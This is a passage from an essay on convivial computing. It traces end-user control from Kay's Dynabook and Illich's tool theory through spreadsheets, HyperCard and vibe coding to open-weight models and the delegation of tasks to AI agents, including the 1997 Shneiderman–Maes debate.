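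Xerox had already taken a similar step with the Star, an office computer it sold in the early 1980s for nearly $20,000. Its designers studied the tasks of typical office workers and built the system around those tasks, so owners could not easily rearrange it. Maxwell sees this as the change from people who design their own computing to "end-users" who must accept someone else's design. He thinks business was a large part of the reason, because it is hard to sell a machine if each buyer has to work out how to use it.

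The card-file lesson suggests another reason for leaving Smalltalk out. Adults taught by Kay himself had not managed to write a fairly small program, so a company that put Smalltalk in every machine would still have had to teach its customers to design software. That was a good reason to supply teaching and worked examples with the language, but not to leave it out, because customers who never wanted to program could have ignored it.

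Cheaper computers had kept more of this freedom. The Apple II of 1977 and many other home computers let their owners type programs in BASIC, a simple language for beginners, as soon as they started up. Even so, Kay hated the small computers of the late 1970s, in which he saw "no hint that anyone who had ever designed software was involved". His criticism covered the Altair's generation and Felsenstein's work. These computers were open to anyone willing to learn but gave beginners little help. The Macintosh was easier for beginners, though they could change less of it.

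Both ideas led to portable computers. Kay helped develop the NoteTaker, a 1978 Xerox prototype that he used on an aeroplane. In 1981 the Osborne Computer Corporation released the Osborne 1, which cost $1,795 with its software. Felsenstein had engineered it to fit under an airline seat. He noticed how much it looked like the NoteTaker, but said the basic design had been circulating in the industry since at least 1978.

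Felsenstein was pleased that ordinary users, whom he called "vernacular", a word he took from Illich, mastered the smallest details of IBM's personal computer and taught other people. He had hoped computers would become part of shared places, and was disappointed that people used them separately, as consumer goods. Kay called the Macintosh the first personal computer good enough to criticise. In his 1998 message he described personal computing as an environment of "endlessly extensible tools" and said the predictions made for it had yet to come true.

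## Who can change the software and who controls the model

Macintosh owners could open windows and choose from menus, but they did not have the Smalltalk system for rebuilding either. How much that matters depends on the kind of control a person wants. People use a program when they decide when to run it and what to do with it. They adjust it when they change something its makers left open, such as a typeface or a keyboard shortcut. They reprogram it when they give it an ability its makers did not plan. They govern what it depends on when they have a say over things it needs to run, such as an operating system, a company's server or a language model.

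A person can have a lot of control at one level and none at another. A programmer may be able to rewrite every line of an app on her phone, yet the app can still stop working when the company behind it switches off a server it depends on.

### Any control the user wants

In *Constrained Design Processes* (1987), the University of Colorado computer scientists Fischer and Lemke applied Illich's idea to software. They arranged programs along a "spectrum of conviviality". At one end were general-purpose programming languages, which make everything possible but even simple jobs laborious. At the other were turn-key systems, ready-made programs that are easy to use unless someone needs a feature the maker left out. They thought most software sat near one end or the other, and they did not claim that the computers of their day were convivial.

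One of their better examples was EMACS, a text editor popular with programmers. A newcomer can just type. More ambitious users can learn some of its 462 commands, change its settings, write small extensions in a language built into the editor, or alter the editor itself. Each step requires more knowledge of how EMACS works than the last, but users can stop at any point.

From this they concluded that a convivial tool should give users "any desired control" without requiring them to exercise it. The second half follows Illich's condition that people may use a tool as seldom as they like. Fischer and Lemke did not think more control was always better. They welcomed automatic gearboxes, as well as compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions and spare the programmer much bookkeeping. They also compared two systems for preparing documents. TeX lets authors place every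 mark on the page, while with Scribe they only label the parts and an expert decides the appearance. Which one suits an author depends on how much the author cares about how the page looks.

They also did not expect ordinary users to build tools as good as a professional's. They judged a tool by what happens when people want to do something its designer did not foresee. For example, a lawyer may need a change to a legal program that almost no other lawyer needs, and may be unable to explain it to the developers. Fischer (2026), in *Mindsets, Cultures, and Technologies*, reports a similar problem with SimCity, a city simulation game. Urban planners did not use it in their work, mainly because they could not add anything its designers had left out.

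The highest level in the EMACS example is reprogramming the editor. In 1987 the levels covered most of what mattered, because a copy of the editor kept working whatever its authors did later.

### Spreadsheets and HyperCard

Fischer and Lemke put the spreadsheet between the two ends of their spectrum. Since VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, millions of people who would not call themselves programmers have written formulas. Litt, Horowitz and colleagues explain why in *Malleable software* (2025), an essay from the research lab Ink & Switch. Someone who receives a complicated spreadsheet can read it, then change a number in an input cell, then add a label, then alter a formula, and no step is much harder than the one before.

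The essay takes the idea of a "gentle slope" from Allan MacLean and colleagues at a Xerox laboratory in Europe. In 1990 they drew a chart with the power of a change along the bottom and the skill it requires up the side. In most software the line stays flat through the settings and then rises steeply, because the next change requires programming. Their own system, Buttons, added steps in between. Users could move or recolour a button, then edit the values it used, and only at the most advanced level write new behaviour in the programming language Lisp.

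Anyone who opens a spreadsheet is already running the full editor, so there is nothing else to install. Spreadsheets also tend to look rough, which makes people less afraid of spoiling them.

HyperCard, which Apple released for the Macintosh in 1987, built the slope out of explicit settings. Its users made stacks of "cards" holding text, pictures and buttons, and chose one of five levels:

| Level | What the user could do |
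|---|---|
| 1 | Read and browse the cards |
| 2 and 3 | Edit text and pictures directly on the screen |
| 4 | Add buttons and link cards together |
| 5 | Write programs in a scripting language, HyperTalk |

HyperCard users could explore at a low level without breaking anything, and move up when they had a reason to. The program restored part of what the Macintosh had left out, and it meets Fischer and Lemke's principle about as well as any program has. But its users had no say in its future. Apple never made a version for its next operating system, stopped selling HyperCard in 2004, and left people with stacks that new Macs could not open.

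### Why most software is still closed

Litt and colleagues call software malleable if anyone can adapt it with little effort, and think that most software today is not. One of them worked in a team that tracked its jobs with index cards taped to a wall. The team kept changing the layout, moving a line of tape or setting aside a corner for a special kind of card. After switching to a web-based tracker, the team dropped the special corner because the software couldn't show one, and other experiments that used to take minutes could now take hours. Litt and colleagues also cite the doctor and writer Atul Gawande, who describes how doctors used to skip irrelevant boxes on a paper medical form but must fill in every box in the software that replaced it.

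Users can get round this in several ways, each with a limit. Settings offer only the choices that developers thought of. Plugins, small additions that other people write, work only where developers have provided a place for them, and installing one is far easier than making one. Browser extensions can change a website against its owner's wishes, as advertisement blockers do, but may stop working when the site changes. Open-source software allows any change, but even a skilled programmer has to set up tools and study unfamiliar code before altering the colour of a button.

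The essay acknowledges mass-produced software's gains in polish, price and security. Its case is strongest for people with unusual needs and for groups with someone able to help. In another of Gawande's stories, a neurosurgeon and a computing analyst reworked their department's records system to make it faster. Most of their colleagues presumably benefited without changing anything themselves.

Ink & Switch has tried to build an alternative called Patchwork, which keeps documents and the code for tools in the same shared store. While writing an essay in Patchwork, the team could not easily see how long each section was, so one member made a word counter with AI help in a few minutes. A colleague who wanted it only needed a link. Another tool, for tracking feedback requests, went largely unused. The researchers have not settled who decides what happens to a shared tool, or how people can safely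 run changes written by strangers.

They also doubt that AI alone will produce malleable software. They compare an AI that writes code in a world of closed apps to a talented sous chef working in a food court, where customers can only order from the menu, rather than in a kitchen. The AI can write a new program, but it can do little to change a closed program that somebody already relies on.

### Software on request

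Even so, AI has brought Kay's aim closer than anything since the spreadsheet. Kay wrote in 1984, in a passage Fischer and Lemke quote, that users must be able to tailor a system to their wants, and that anything less would be as absurd as making people assemble essays from paragraphs already written. A language model can supply the design ideas that the adults in his card-file lesson lacked, so someone can now get a card file by describing it in ordinary words.

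The case fits Kay's rule as well as his aim, because most people who want a card file are doing work such as running a choir or a clinic, and the program is only a material for that work.

Programmers call this practice vibe coding, which usually means describing software to a model, running the result, and asking for changes without studying the code. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) follows a woman with no software background from an educational management programme at the University of Bucharest. She wrote a specification, had Google's tool generate the app, tested it and got its faults corrected, all in Romanian. The tool made significant mistakes, and one success does not show how many others would have given up. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) reports early promise, with important caveats, in health apps made by clinicians with little or no coding experience.

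Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, takes the idea further and imagines a computer with no fixed applications. A user types "To Stephanie" on a blank page. The system fills in her address, adds a space for the message and, once the user mentions the shop, offers to include the couple's shared shopping list. Rost counts the Dynabook among the forerunners but notes that its users had to build each ability themselves. The scenario is only an illustration. Rost accepts that ordinary applications are easier to learn and predict, and warns that people may not be able to see how a model has interpreted them. A tool that changes form with each use also leaves its user with little to master or to teach a neighbour.

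Kay wanted people to have software that suited them and to become fluent in a new medium. Describing a program to a model achieves the first goal far more reliably than the second. If Beth, in his 1972 story, had asked a model to add gravity to her game, she would have had it within a minute but would not have learned about coordinates.

### A household budget

Suppose a couple want to know how much they can still spend each month. They ask a model to write a program that reads their bank statement, sorts the payments into groups such as food and rent, and shows what is left. In March, a yearly insurance bill of £600 makes it look as if they have overspent. They ask the model to spread yearly bills over twelve months, and the program now counts £50 a month. They can get this change without anyone at a software company having to foresee it.

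The couple could also have bought a budgeting app or made a spreadsheet. The choices differ at each level of control:

| Level | Budgeting app | Spreadsheet | Program from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Easy from the first day | Easy once somebody has set it up | Easy once the main faults are out |
| Adjusting | Only the settings the company offers | Labels, layout and numbers, by hand | Almost any change they can describe |
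| Reprogramming | Not possible | Possible for anyone who learns formulas | The model can do it, but they cannot read the code |
| Governing what it depends on | The company can change or close it | The maker can change the program, but others can open the file | A copy at home keeps running; the AI company controls the model that changes it |

The model-written program helps the couple most at the level of adjustment. They can shape it as closely as they could shape a spreadsheet, with much less effort. But unless they ask for a settings page, every change goes through the model, and Litt and colleagues think people should be able to make the tiniest changes directly. At the level of reprogramming, the couple can have any part of the program changed quickly, but they don't know which parts the rest depends on.

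Some faults are easy to catch without reading code. In April the couple spend £2,000 and get £80 back for a coat they returned, so they have really spent £1,920. The program mistakes the refund for a payment and reports £2,080. They began the month with £500 and earned £2,400:

£500 + £2,400 − £2,080 = £820

The bank's balance is £980. The program's differs by £160, twice the refund, and once the couple tell the model this, it will very probably find the fault. Other faults don't affect the balance, such as the program sending a copy of the statement to a website. To catch that, the couple would have to read the code, ask another program to check it, or at least know that the danger exists.

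They may also have asked for the wrong program. If their wages arrive irregularly, even an accurate monthly total could mislead them. Fischer gives an example of this kind of error in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, a workshop paper of June 2026. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that nobody could force from outside. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors worked as specified, but the regulators had assumed that danger would come from the cabin. Fischer argues that language models are much better at solving a problem as stated than at questioning how it is stated. He cites a 2025 experiment in which experienced designers got new ways of seeing a problem from a model, while inexperienced ones did not.

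### Whether people can repair what they get

*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) explains that visual programs suit vibe coding because they are slow to write, but a user can see whether they behave properly. Its main result, which fits the budget example, is that the people who do best at vibe coding tend to write well and to have done well in computer science. With a model, people don't need to write code, but they still aren't equally able to get good software.

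The best comparison of beginners with professionals is *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a February 2026 survey of 162 people who practised vibe coding: 54 with no training in programming, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups saw that AI-written code could be useful and could also be wrong. But people with less experience were more likely to ask the model for another attempt than to look for the fault, and found it harder to understand the code when something broke. Non-developers were the only group to report never checking code before they used it, whereas about 45 per cent of professionals said they always checked it.

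The researchers conclude that vibe coding is only "partially democratising". The survey supports this, though it records what people said about their habits and did not test their programs. The boundaries between its groups are also unclear, since 25 of the 96 people who had described their own experience four weeks earlier now described it differently, mostly by moving towards the novice group. The survey cannot show how often a missed fault did any harm, which may be hardly ever for a timer or a shopping list.

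*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a case in which a non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the model, hoping each new version would work. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current agent would usually run the program and fix such errors before the user saw them. This helps less when a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, because there is no error message and somebody has to notice the mistake.

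A geoscientist whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed for a 2009 article spent about an hour a day writing programs to analyse his data, after three months of learning to program. He said a professional developer sitting beside him would not have helped much, because his needs changed as the research went on and he could never say exactly what he wanted. He also said that if a developer did write a program for him, he would not know whether it was right without looking at the code. A model solves the first problem well because it can keep revising a program, but he would still have to check the code.

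In 1987, Fischer and Lemke warned that "intelligent" tools that do not show how they work leave the user feeling like an observer. Their answer was WIDES, a kit for designing a program's windows. When the user picked a suggestion from a menu, such as adding a title or a border, the kit wrote the code and displayed it alongside, so the user could learn from it and later edit it. Because the kit combined tested parts, its users could not make a fatal error. But it could produce only simple windows, and one person who tried it could not tell what two of the menu items meant until after clicking on them. A current AI model can write a much wider range of software, but its users lose the safety of working with a small set of tested parts.

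In his longer paper, Fischer worries that with vibe coding, people will have the model regenerate a program instead of changing it bit by bit and coming to understand it as they do. He calls the choice between the two approaches an open empirical question. He also accepts that many people do not want to design anything, and that someone who uses a tool passively may be saving attention for other things.

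### The model behind the program

Fischer's more serious objection concerns the language model underneath the software. His research field, end-user development, studies how people who are not professional programmers create and change software. It used to deal with two layers: the things people make, such as a spreadsheet, and the environment in which they make them. Language models add a third, which he calls the substrate. In the workshop paper he describes it as centrally trained, largely opaque and impossible for its users to modify.

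The couple depend on the model for decisions as well as labour, which makes it different from the other layers that people have always depended on but could not change. Hardly anyone can alter a processor, and Fischer himself had praised compilers. But a compiler carries out what the programmer's text specifies, and does so the same way every time, while a model fills in whatever the request leaves out. When the couple ask for a budget program, the model's training determines how the program treats refunds and where it stores their bank statement. The company can also replace the model with a new version that handles these things differently.

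Users can shape a model's behaviour to some extent by supplying their own documents for it to draw on (retrieval) or by paying for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples they choose. Fischer regards these as limited adaptations that leave control with the developer. He expects developers to keep that control because large models are expensive and complicated, and because safety gives companies a reason not to give it up.

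He therefore proposes a principle of "substrate accountability". Systems that contain language models should disclose how the model works and which version people are using, offer more than one model, and give the communities concerned some oversight. The first three are ordinary demands that a buyer could write into a contract. The paper does not specify who would sit on the oversight body or what it could order a company to do.

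### The withdrawal of June 2026

In 2026, users of Anthropic's best models experienced the same dependence on a model as the couple. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. An executive order of the same month had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the United States now licenses models in practice.

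For 19 days, nobody who relied on those models could use them, whatever their settings, skill or subscription. Programs that the models had already written kept running, but people could no longer change them with the same model, and they lost any service that called on the models as it ran.

The loss was limited because other models remained. The couple could have taken their budget program to a competitor, since the code was theirs and any capable model can read it. This is a good argument for Fischer's demand that people have a choice of models. That choice would not have helped much if the order had covered every leading company, and switching is easier for a household than for a hospital that has tested its procedures on one model.

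### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models partly solve the problem. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable equipment can keep a copy, run it without asking permission and train it further. No company or government can switch off a copy on somebody's own computer. The owner can also be sure the model will be the same next year, unlike the user of a commercial chatbot.

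The equipment needed to run a strong open-weight model is a serious obstacle. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released at the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, about forty times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Smaller models run on laptops but are less capable, so most people who want a strong open-weight model rent access from a company that hosts it. They can at least switch to another company that offers the same model. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, and most come from a few Chinese firms.

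A programmer can search a program's published source code for the line that deals with refunds, but a model's published parameters are billions of numbers with no such line. Someone with a copy of the parameters can change the model's behaviour by training it on new examples, then test whether the change worked and whether it made something else worse. Few people with a copy could train a comparable model from scratch, so most depend on the original company for the next one.

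The history of free software suggests a further difficulty. Konrad Hinsen's *Conviviality in computational science* (2026) describes thirty years of trying to give scientists tools they could understand and change. Hinsen, who studies proteins at a research centre in Orléans, found in the 1990s that his field relied on three big simulation programs that very few people could modify. He helped create the numerical tools that made the programming language Python useful to scientists, and in 1997 published a library for simulating molecules that other researchers could extend. Some doctoral students extended it, but a few asked him not to tell their supervisors because their groups were supposed to use one of the big programs.

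The library fell out of use although nobody took it away. By Hinsen's account, from about 2005 the developers of scientific Python prioritized attracting new users over sparing existing ones the work of adapting to changes. Python 3 could not run many older programs unaltered, and the community pressed everyone to move to it. Hinsen could not find the money to convert the library, which would have meant checking it line by line, rewriting parts of it, and doing more such work at each later change. He writes that it is now harder to run a five-year-old Python script than a forty-year-old Fortran program.

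He had a stake in the outcome, and others would say that scientific Python serves far more researchers now than it did in 2000. His case still shows that the right to change a program is of little use without the time to keep it working as the technology around it changes. Python 2's code was public, so anyone could have continued to maintain it. An open-weight model could also become hard to run if software and hardware makers stopped supporting it, even for people who still had the file.

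Hinsen also predicts that very large AI systems, if science adopts them widely, will establish a radical monopoly over research and over how societies manage knowledge. He offers little argument for this. The test would be whether scientists who declined to use these systems could still get jobs and grants and have their work considered. The essay's only evidence on this is the doctoral students who hid their choice of software.

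### Owning a tool and controlling it

Illich wanted people to ask first whether anybody could control a given tool in the public interest, and only then whether a company, a state or a co-operative should own it. He did not expect a change of owner to fix the damage that tools do, and he believed some tools had properties that made it meaningless to speak of owning them.

The June withdrawal supports this in one respect. Anthropic owned its models but could not keep them on sale. Nationalising the company would not have helped users either, because the government was what removed the models.

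Open-weight models spread ownership very widely, but they do less to provide the kind of control Illich had in mind. If a model turns out to help people break into hospital networks, its maker cannot recall the copies, and a community can hardly set limits on a file that anyone can copy. Kell's *Convivial Design Heuristics for Software Systems* describes conviviality as a balance between the individual's freedom to act and everyone's freedom from domination. An open-weight model favours the individual's freedom. A model that runs only on its maker's computers can be limited. The June order limited two such models, but their users had no part in the decision.

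Hinsen shares Illich's concern with scale. He says that convivial computing requires a limit on the size of computations, because colleagues cannot repeat or inspect work that needs a supercomputer. He would let scientists keep using supercomputers, but wants them to acknowledge this drawback and compensate for it, for instance by governing the machines democratically. Researchers who share a supercomputer could perhaps do that, since they can identify one another and meet. The users of a commercial language model number in the hundreds of millions, live under different governments, and have no common forum.

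## Using a tool and delegating to an agent

People who use a commercial language model have little say over the model, but they choose what to ask of it. When they use an agent, they state a goal and leave most of the later choices to the agent. An agent is still a tool by Illich's definition. In a passage Mitcham quotes, Illich counts systems that produce "knowledge" or "decisions" as tools, alongside drills and brooms. But Illich's conditions and Kay's rule both assume that a person directs the tool throughout the activity, and an agent needs direction mainly at the start.

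### One request, step by step

Suppose a choir's usual hall is closed for repairs. The secretary asks an agent to find another hall within two miles that is available for eight Thursday evenings and costs at most £40 an evening, then to book it and tell the members.

The agent's software adds this request to text the model already has. That text includes instructions from the company that built the agent, perhaps notes on the secretary's earlier requests, and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the web, filling in a form or sending an email. The model then writes a plan to list the halls, compare prices and dates, choose a hall, book it and write to the members. Some agents wait for the user to approve the plan, while others begin at once.

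The model requests each action in a short written command, and the software adds the result to the text. In this case the search finds nine halls. The model drops two that are too far away and three that list no price online. Of the four left, the cheapest one available on all eight dates is a school hall at £32 an evening.

Before paying, the agent reopens the booking page and compares the dates and price with the request. It then stops, because its software requires a person's approval for payments. The secretary sees the name of the hall and the total of £256, and approves the payment. The agent books the hall, emails forty members and reports that it has finished.

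The secretary made decisions when she worded the request, approved the payment and accepted the result. In between, the model decided to measure two miles from the old hall, ignore halls without a listed price and prefer the cheapest. The check would have caught a wrong date, but it could not reveal that the school hall has no piano, because the request did not mention one.

Designers decide how many of these choices the user sees. Smashing Magazine's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026) describes how a design team chose which steps to show in an AI system that handles insurance claims. The team hid a routine check on a server but showed the comparison of a repair estimate with the car's market value, because this affects the payout. By that standard, the choir's agent should report that it left out three halls. The team also wanted people to feel that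 a 30-second wait was producing something valuable. That may reassure them, but seeing a step doesn't let them change it.

With direct manipulation, the secretary might look at a map with nine dots and drag a slider for the price. The three halls without a price could stay on the map in grey. She notices that one of them is a street away from the old hall, remembers that it has a piano, and phones. This takes her an hour instead of a few minutes, and she still has to write to forty people. The agent does the clerical part better, but the map lets her use knowledge she did not think to include in a request.

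A third possibility is to make the job so simple that it needs no assistant. Mark Weiser of Xerox defended this approach in a 1992 talk, *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, using the example of an aeroplane about to hit another. An agent would act as a co-pilot and call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred a cockpit that always kept information about the surrounding airspace in the background. A shared calendar of the town's halls would do something similar for the choir.

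### The debate of 1997

Computer scientists argued about this choice long before language models. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates held that year. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for systems in which users point at what they want, act in small reversible steps and see each result within about a tenth of a second. Pattie Maes, of MIT, built software agents.

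Shneiderman argued that people take responsibility for their decisions when they understand a system, can predict it and feel in control. He showed a program that displayed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to narrow the choice, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders in Maryland by age and days spent waiting for a treatment plan. The researchers first took some odd lines in it for a bug, but the dots were young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on drug charges. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern people might notice.

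Shneiderman also thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents made computers look responsible for failures that programmers or operators had caused. In the second debate, he gave the example of a colleague who had borrowed his autofocus camera. The colleague did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman divided the blame among the colleague, himself for not explaining the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer.

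Maes replied that a display works best when information is well organised and users are trained. The web was neither organised nor stable, most of its users had no training, and people had more to keep track of every year, so they had to delegate. Her agents learned a person's interests and acted on them unprompted. One looked ahead through the links on a web page for subjects its user often read about. In another system, Kasbah, people could tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, go no lower than $9 and hold out for most of two months.

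Her best argument was that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would not want to repair it. She said it did not matter that she would never learn about cars, as long as she could always call a mechanic, because she wanted to learn other things. She also accepted losing some control over the details of the repair, but not over whether it was done well. In a 1995 statement collected by Elon University, an advocate of agents similarly accepted that delegated work is never done quite as one wants.

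Maes and Shneiderman both shifted their positions during the debates. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt itself out of sight, as a car engine does, if its behaviour stayed predictable to the user.

Since then, direct manipulation has become the normal way to use a phone, and shopping and property websites let people filter by price and place much as Shneiderman's film program did. Maes was right that direct manipulation would not be enough for the web, where people rely on search engines and automatic recommendations. Language models have also weakened Shneiderman's argument that nobody could program an agent to anticipate enough, because nobody has to program each case now. A current agent can look for odd patterns in a table of 4,700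 records.

Maes worked on tasks where an error, such as suggesting the wrong web page, would do little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. That limit has not lasted either. Companies now offer agents that can spend money and run programs on a user's computer. In 1995 Maes had foreseen that people would ask who was responsible when an agent bought something they did not want. Rogers interviewed her some thirty years later in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* and found her as optimistic as ever.

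Neither of them said much about whose interests an agent serves. Recommendation systems learn people's tastes, as Maes wanted, but the companies that run them earn money from attention and sales. *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, a 2026 post on Mark Nottingham's website, contrasts AI agents with the web browser, which engineers have long called a "user agent". A browser limits what websites can do on the computer, and people negotiate in public how to balance the interests of sites and users. An AI agent that can read its owner's mail and pay from the owner's account does not yet have such settled limits.

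### When an agent should ask

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft responded to the debate with *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which combines automation with direct manipulation. His example was LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on that probability and the value of each outcome.

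His method can be applied to the choir. Let booking the right hall be worth 10 points and asking the secretary cost 1 point for the interruption. The school keeps the money if she cancels, so booking the wrong hall costs 90 points. If *p* is the probability that the agent has chosen the right hall, and the secretary approves only the right one, the expected values are:

Book without asking: 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*)

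Ask first: 10*p* − 1

Asking is better unless 90(1 − *p*) is less than 1, so the agent should book without asking only if it is about 99 per cent sure. If the school allows cheap cancellation and a mistake loses only 2 points, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. An agent can therefore act more freely when its user can easily undo a mistake.

People often lack the information and the control over the numbers that the calculation relies on. The secretary may approve the wrong hall because nothing on the screen mentions a piano, in which case asking is worth less than the formula assumes. A company that wants its agent to seem effortless has a reason to set the cost of interruptions high, whereas a treasurer who has to account for the £256 might want the agent to ask every time. The agent is convivial only if its user can change that setting.

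### Kay on managing agents

Kay wrote about agents well before the debate. In *Computer Software*, a 1984 article in *Scientific American*, he traced the idea to the computer scientists John McCarthy and Oliver Selfridge, who in the 1950s imagined a program that could take a goal, carry out the details and ask for advice when it got stuck. Kay wanted such a program to act as a librarian, because people could not learn the separate procedures of hundreds of databases. He did not expect agents to be very competent for some time, and thought people would be disappointed if an agent appeared intelligent and fell short.

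Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, an essay published the following year, added agents to the things people communicate with through a computer, which already included themselves, their tools and other people. He described an agent as a guide, a coach and an amanuensis, or somebody who takes dictation. He admitted that managing complicated processes is less romantic than wielding a sword, but credited management with "the creation of civilization itself".

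The blog post *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents* summarises the essay's main distinction between two ways people extend themselves, manipulating tools and persuading others to work towards their goals. People choosing a tool want to know how well they can handle it, but with an agent they most need to know how far to trust it. Kay therefore wanted agents to explain themselves, no matter how people instructed them. He predicted that agents would spread quickly where mistakes are easy to undo and slowly elsewhere. The blogger thinks this prediction has held up well, since AI moved quickly into programming while health care and finance still restrict it. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually reverse an agent's changes.

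None of the roles Kay gave to agents conflicts with his 1977 rule. A coach helps people play without playing for them, and an amanuensis writes down what someone else composes. A librarian searches on a person's behalf, but searching is rarely the person's actual work. Kay's demand for explanations also continues his earlier complaint that people trust things they do not fully understand.

An agent that can do the whole job breaks the rule when it does something its user wanted to do. Repairing Maes's car falls outside the rule because she was never engaged in repairing it. Finding a hall is much the same for a secretary who joined the choir to sing. But an agent would break the rule if a composer asked it to write the choir's next piece. The composer could still choose among the agent's drafts, and Kay respected management, but he never suggested that managing an activity gives people the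 same fluency as practising it.

### Where the guidance comes from

The difference between a composer and a manager of drafts is a difference in guidance, which the scale drawn up by Mitcham separates from energy. Language-model agents belong in its last group, cybernetic devices, but so do a thermostat and a word processor, which leave very different amounts to the user. Dividing guidance into parts separates them:

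| Device | Who sets the aim | Who chooses the steps | Who first notices a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor | The user | The user | The user, on the screen |
| Thermostat | The user | An engineer, in advance | The user, who feels cold |
| Kasbah's selling agent | The user, with exact limits | The user and the programmer, in advance | The user, who sees the price |
| Language-model agent | The user, in outline | The model, during the task | The model, if its checks cover the fault; otherwise the user, later |

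In the first three rows, a person decides the steps, even if it is an engineer the user never meets. With a language-model agent, the makers train the model and the user gives it a goal, but neither has decided the steps, such as what to do about halls that list no price.

The last column determines whether people can correct the tool in time. Mitcham's woodsman learns from one stroke that his axe is dull, while the choir learns at the first rehearsal that the piano is missing. An agent's progress messages are like the gauges on a large machine, because the secretary can judge the work only by the signs a designer chose to show her.

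The user's role also changes if the agent asks for approval too often. Someone who approves one step after another, without the time or knowledge to refuse, can appear to be in control while having nothing to decide. Her position is close to that of Illich's jet pilot, who only operates a machine.

### Illich's age of systems

Illich had treated tools as a permanent part of human life, but from the 1980s he came to think that the idea of a tool had a beginning and an end. Robert (2023), in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking*, explains that Illich dated the beginning to the twelfth century, when scholars started to describe craftsmen's tools as separate from the hands that held them. Aristotle had used the same word for the tool and the hand. Once people could think of an instrument apart from its user, they could imagine one for every purpose, and theologians described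 the sacraments as instruments of God.

Illich called this separation between tool and user "distality". He believed that it began to disappear between about 1970 and 1980, as people came to think of themselves as parts of systems. A system in this sense includes its user. Cayley writes in a 2021 essay, republished by the P2P Foundation as *Ivan Illich on the Transition Towards an Age of Systems*, "One uses a hammer but joins a network." Robert gives the body as an example. In Illich's view, people who accept a description of themselves as an immune system become a small part of a worldwide biomedical system.

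This undermined the argument of *Tools for Conviviality*. Illich told Cayley in 1998 that in the 1970s he had still imagined a person standing in front of a large institution and hoping to use it for his or her own dreams. Two of the seven conditions depend on such a person, because someone must have a purpose before choosing a tool and must be able to put the tool down. Illich's political remedy does too, since a majority can limit its tools only if it can stand back and judge them. If a system also supplies its users' purposes, they may report that they use it freely for their own ends, but their reports will be weak evidence that they do.

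Illich did not replace the conditions with a new set for systems. According to Sacasas's *The Skill of Hospitality*, Illich's interest moved towards friendship and hospitality. In a 1996 radio interview, he told the politician Jerry Brown that hospitality was the one word he would tie hope to, and that it needed a table and a threshold to lead a guest over. This may be good advice about how to live, but it gives designers and legislators much less guidance than the conditions did.

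### Whether people can still stand outside

Robert reports that many of Illich's friends fell into an embarrassed silence when asked about these ideas, and that the philosopher Martin Fortier thought a lack of evidence could refute the notion of distality. Robert himself calls the ideas hypothetical and possibly debatable. It is also unclear how Illich could see the system if nobody can stand outside it. His answer was to study the twelfth century until he felt at home there, and to look at the present from that distance. This suggests that people who know another way of doing things can still judge a system from outside, so the absorption he described cannot be complete.

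An agent seems at first to restore the distance that Illich thought was disappearing. The secretary gives an order, the agent does the work on its own, and she can reject the result or stop using the agent and phone the halls herself. The blogger who wrote about Kay tried an AI assistant that seemed to know him within minutes, but a week later he still felt he had to correct every email it drafted. He had kept his own standard for a good email and could see that the drafts fell short of it.

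People can also replace one agent with another, but this does little for someone who wants no agent at all. If the halls accepted bookings only from agents, the secretary would have to use one to hire a room, and she would have joined a network in Cayley's sense. Illich's earlier idea of a radical monopoly already describes this situation, and it has the advantage that people can test for it by trying to book a hall without an agent.

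His later idea adds something when an agent helps to form the wish it then satisfies. Maes wanted agents to suggest things that people would not have thought of, and remarked that users sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" who wait for a film to be recommended. One such evening does no harm, but an agent that learns from what people accept and offers more of the same gradually helps shape their preferences. Their satisfaction is then no longer independent evidence that the agent serves them well.

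The reply that people can decline is therefore strong against Illich's general claim but weaker in cases like this. It depends on people being able to say what they want before the agent suggests something, and to recognise when they have not got it. The choir's secretary can do both because she has sung in a hall with a piano. A successor who had only ever accepted the agent's choice of hall would have less to compare it with.

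## Computers that converse in ordinary language

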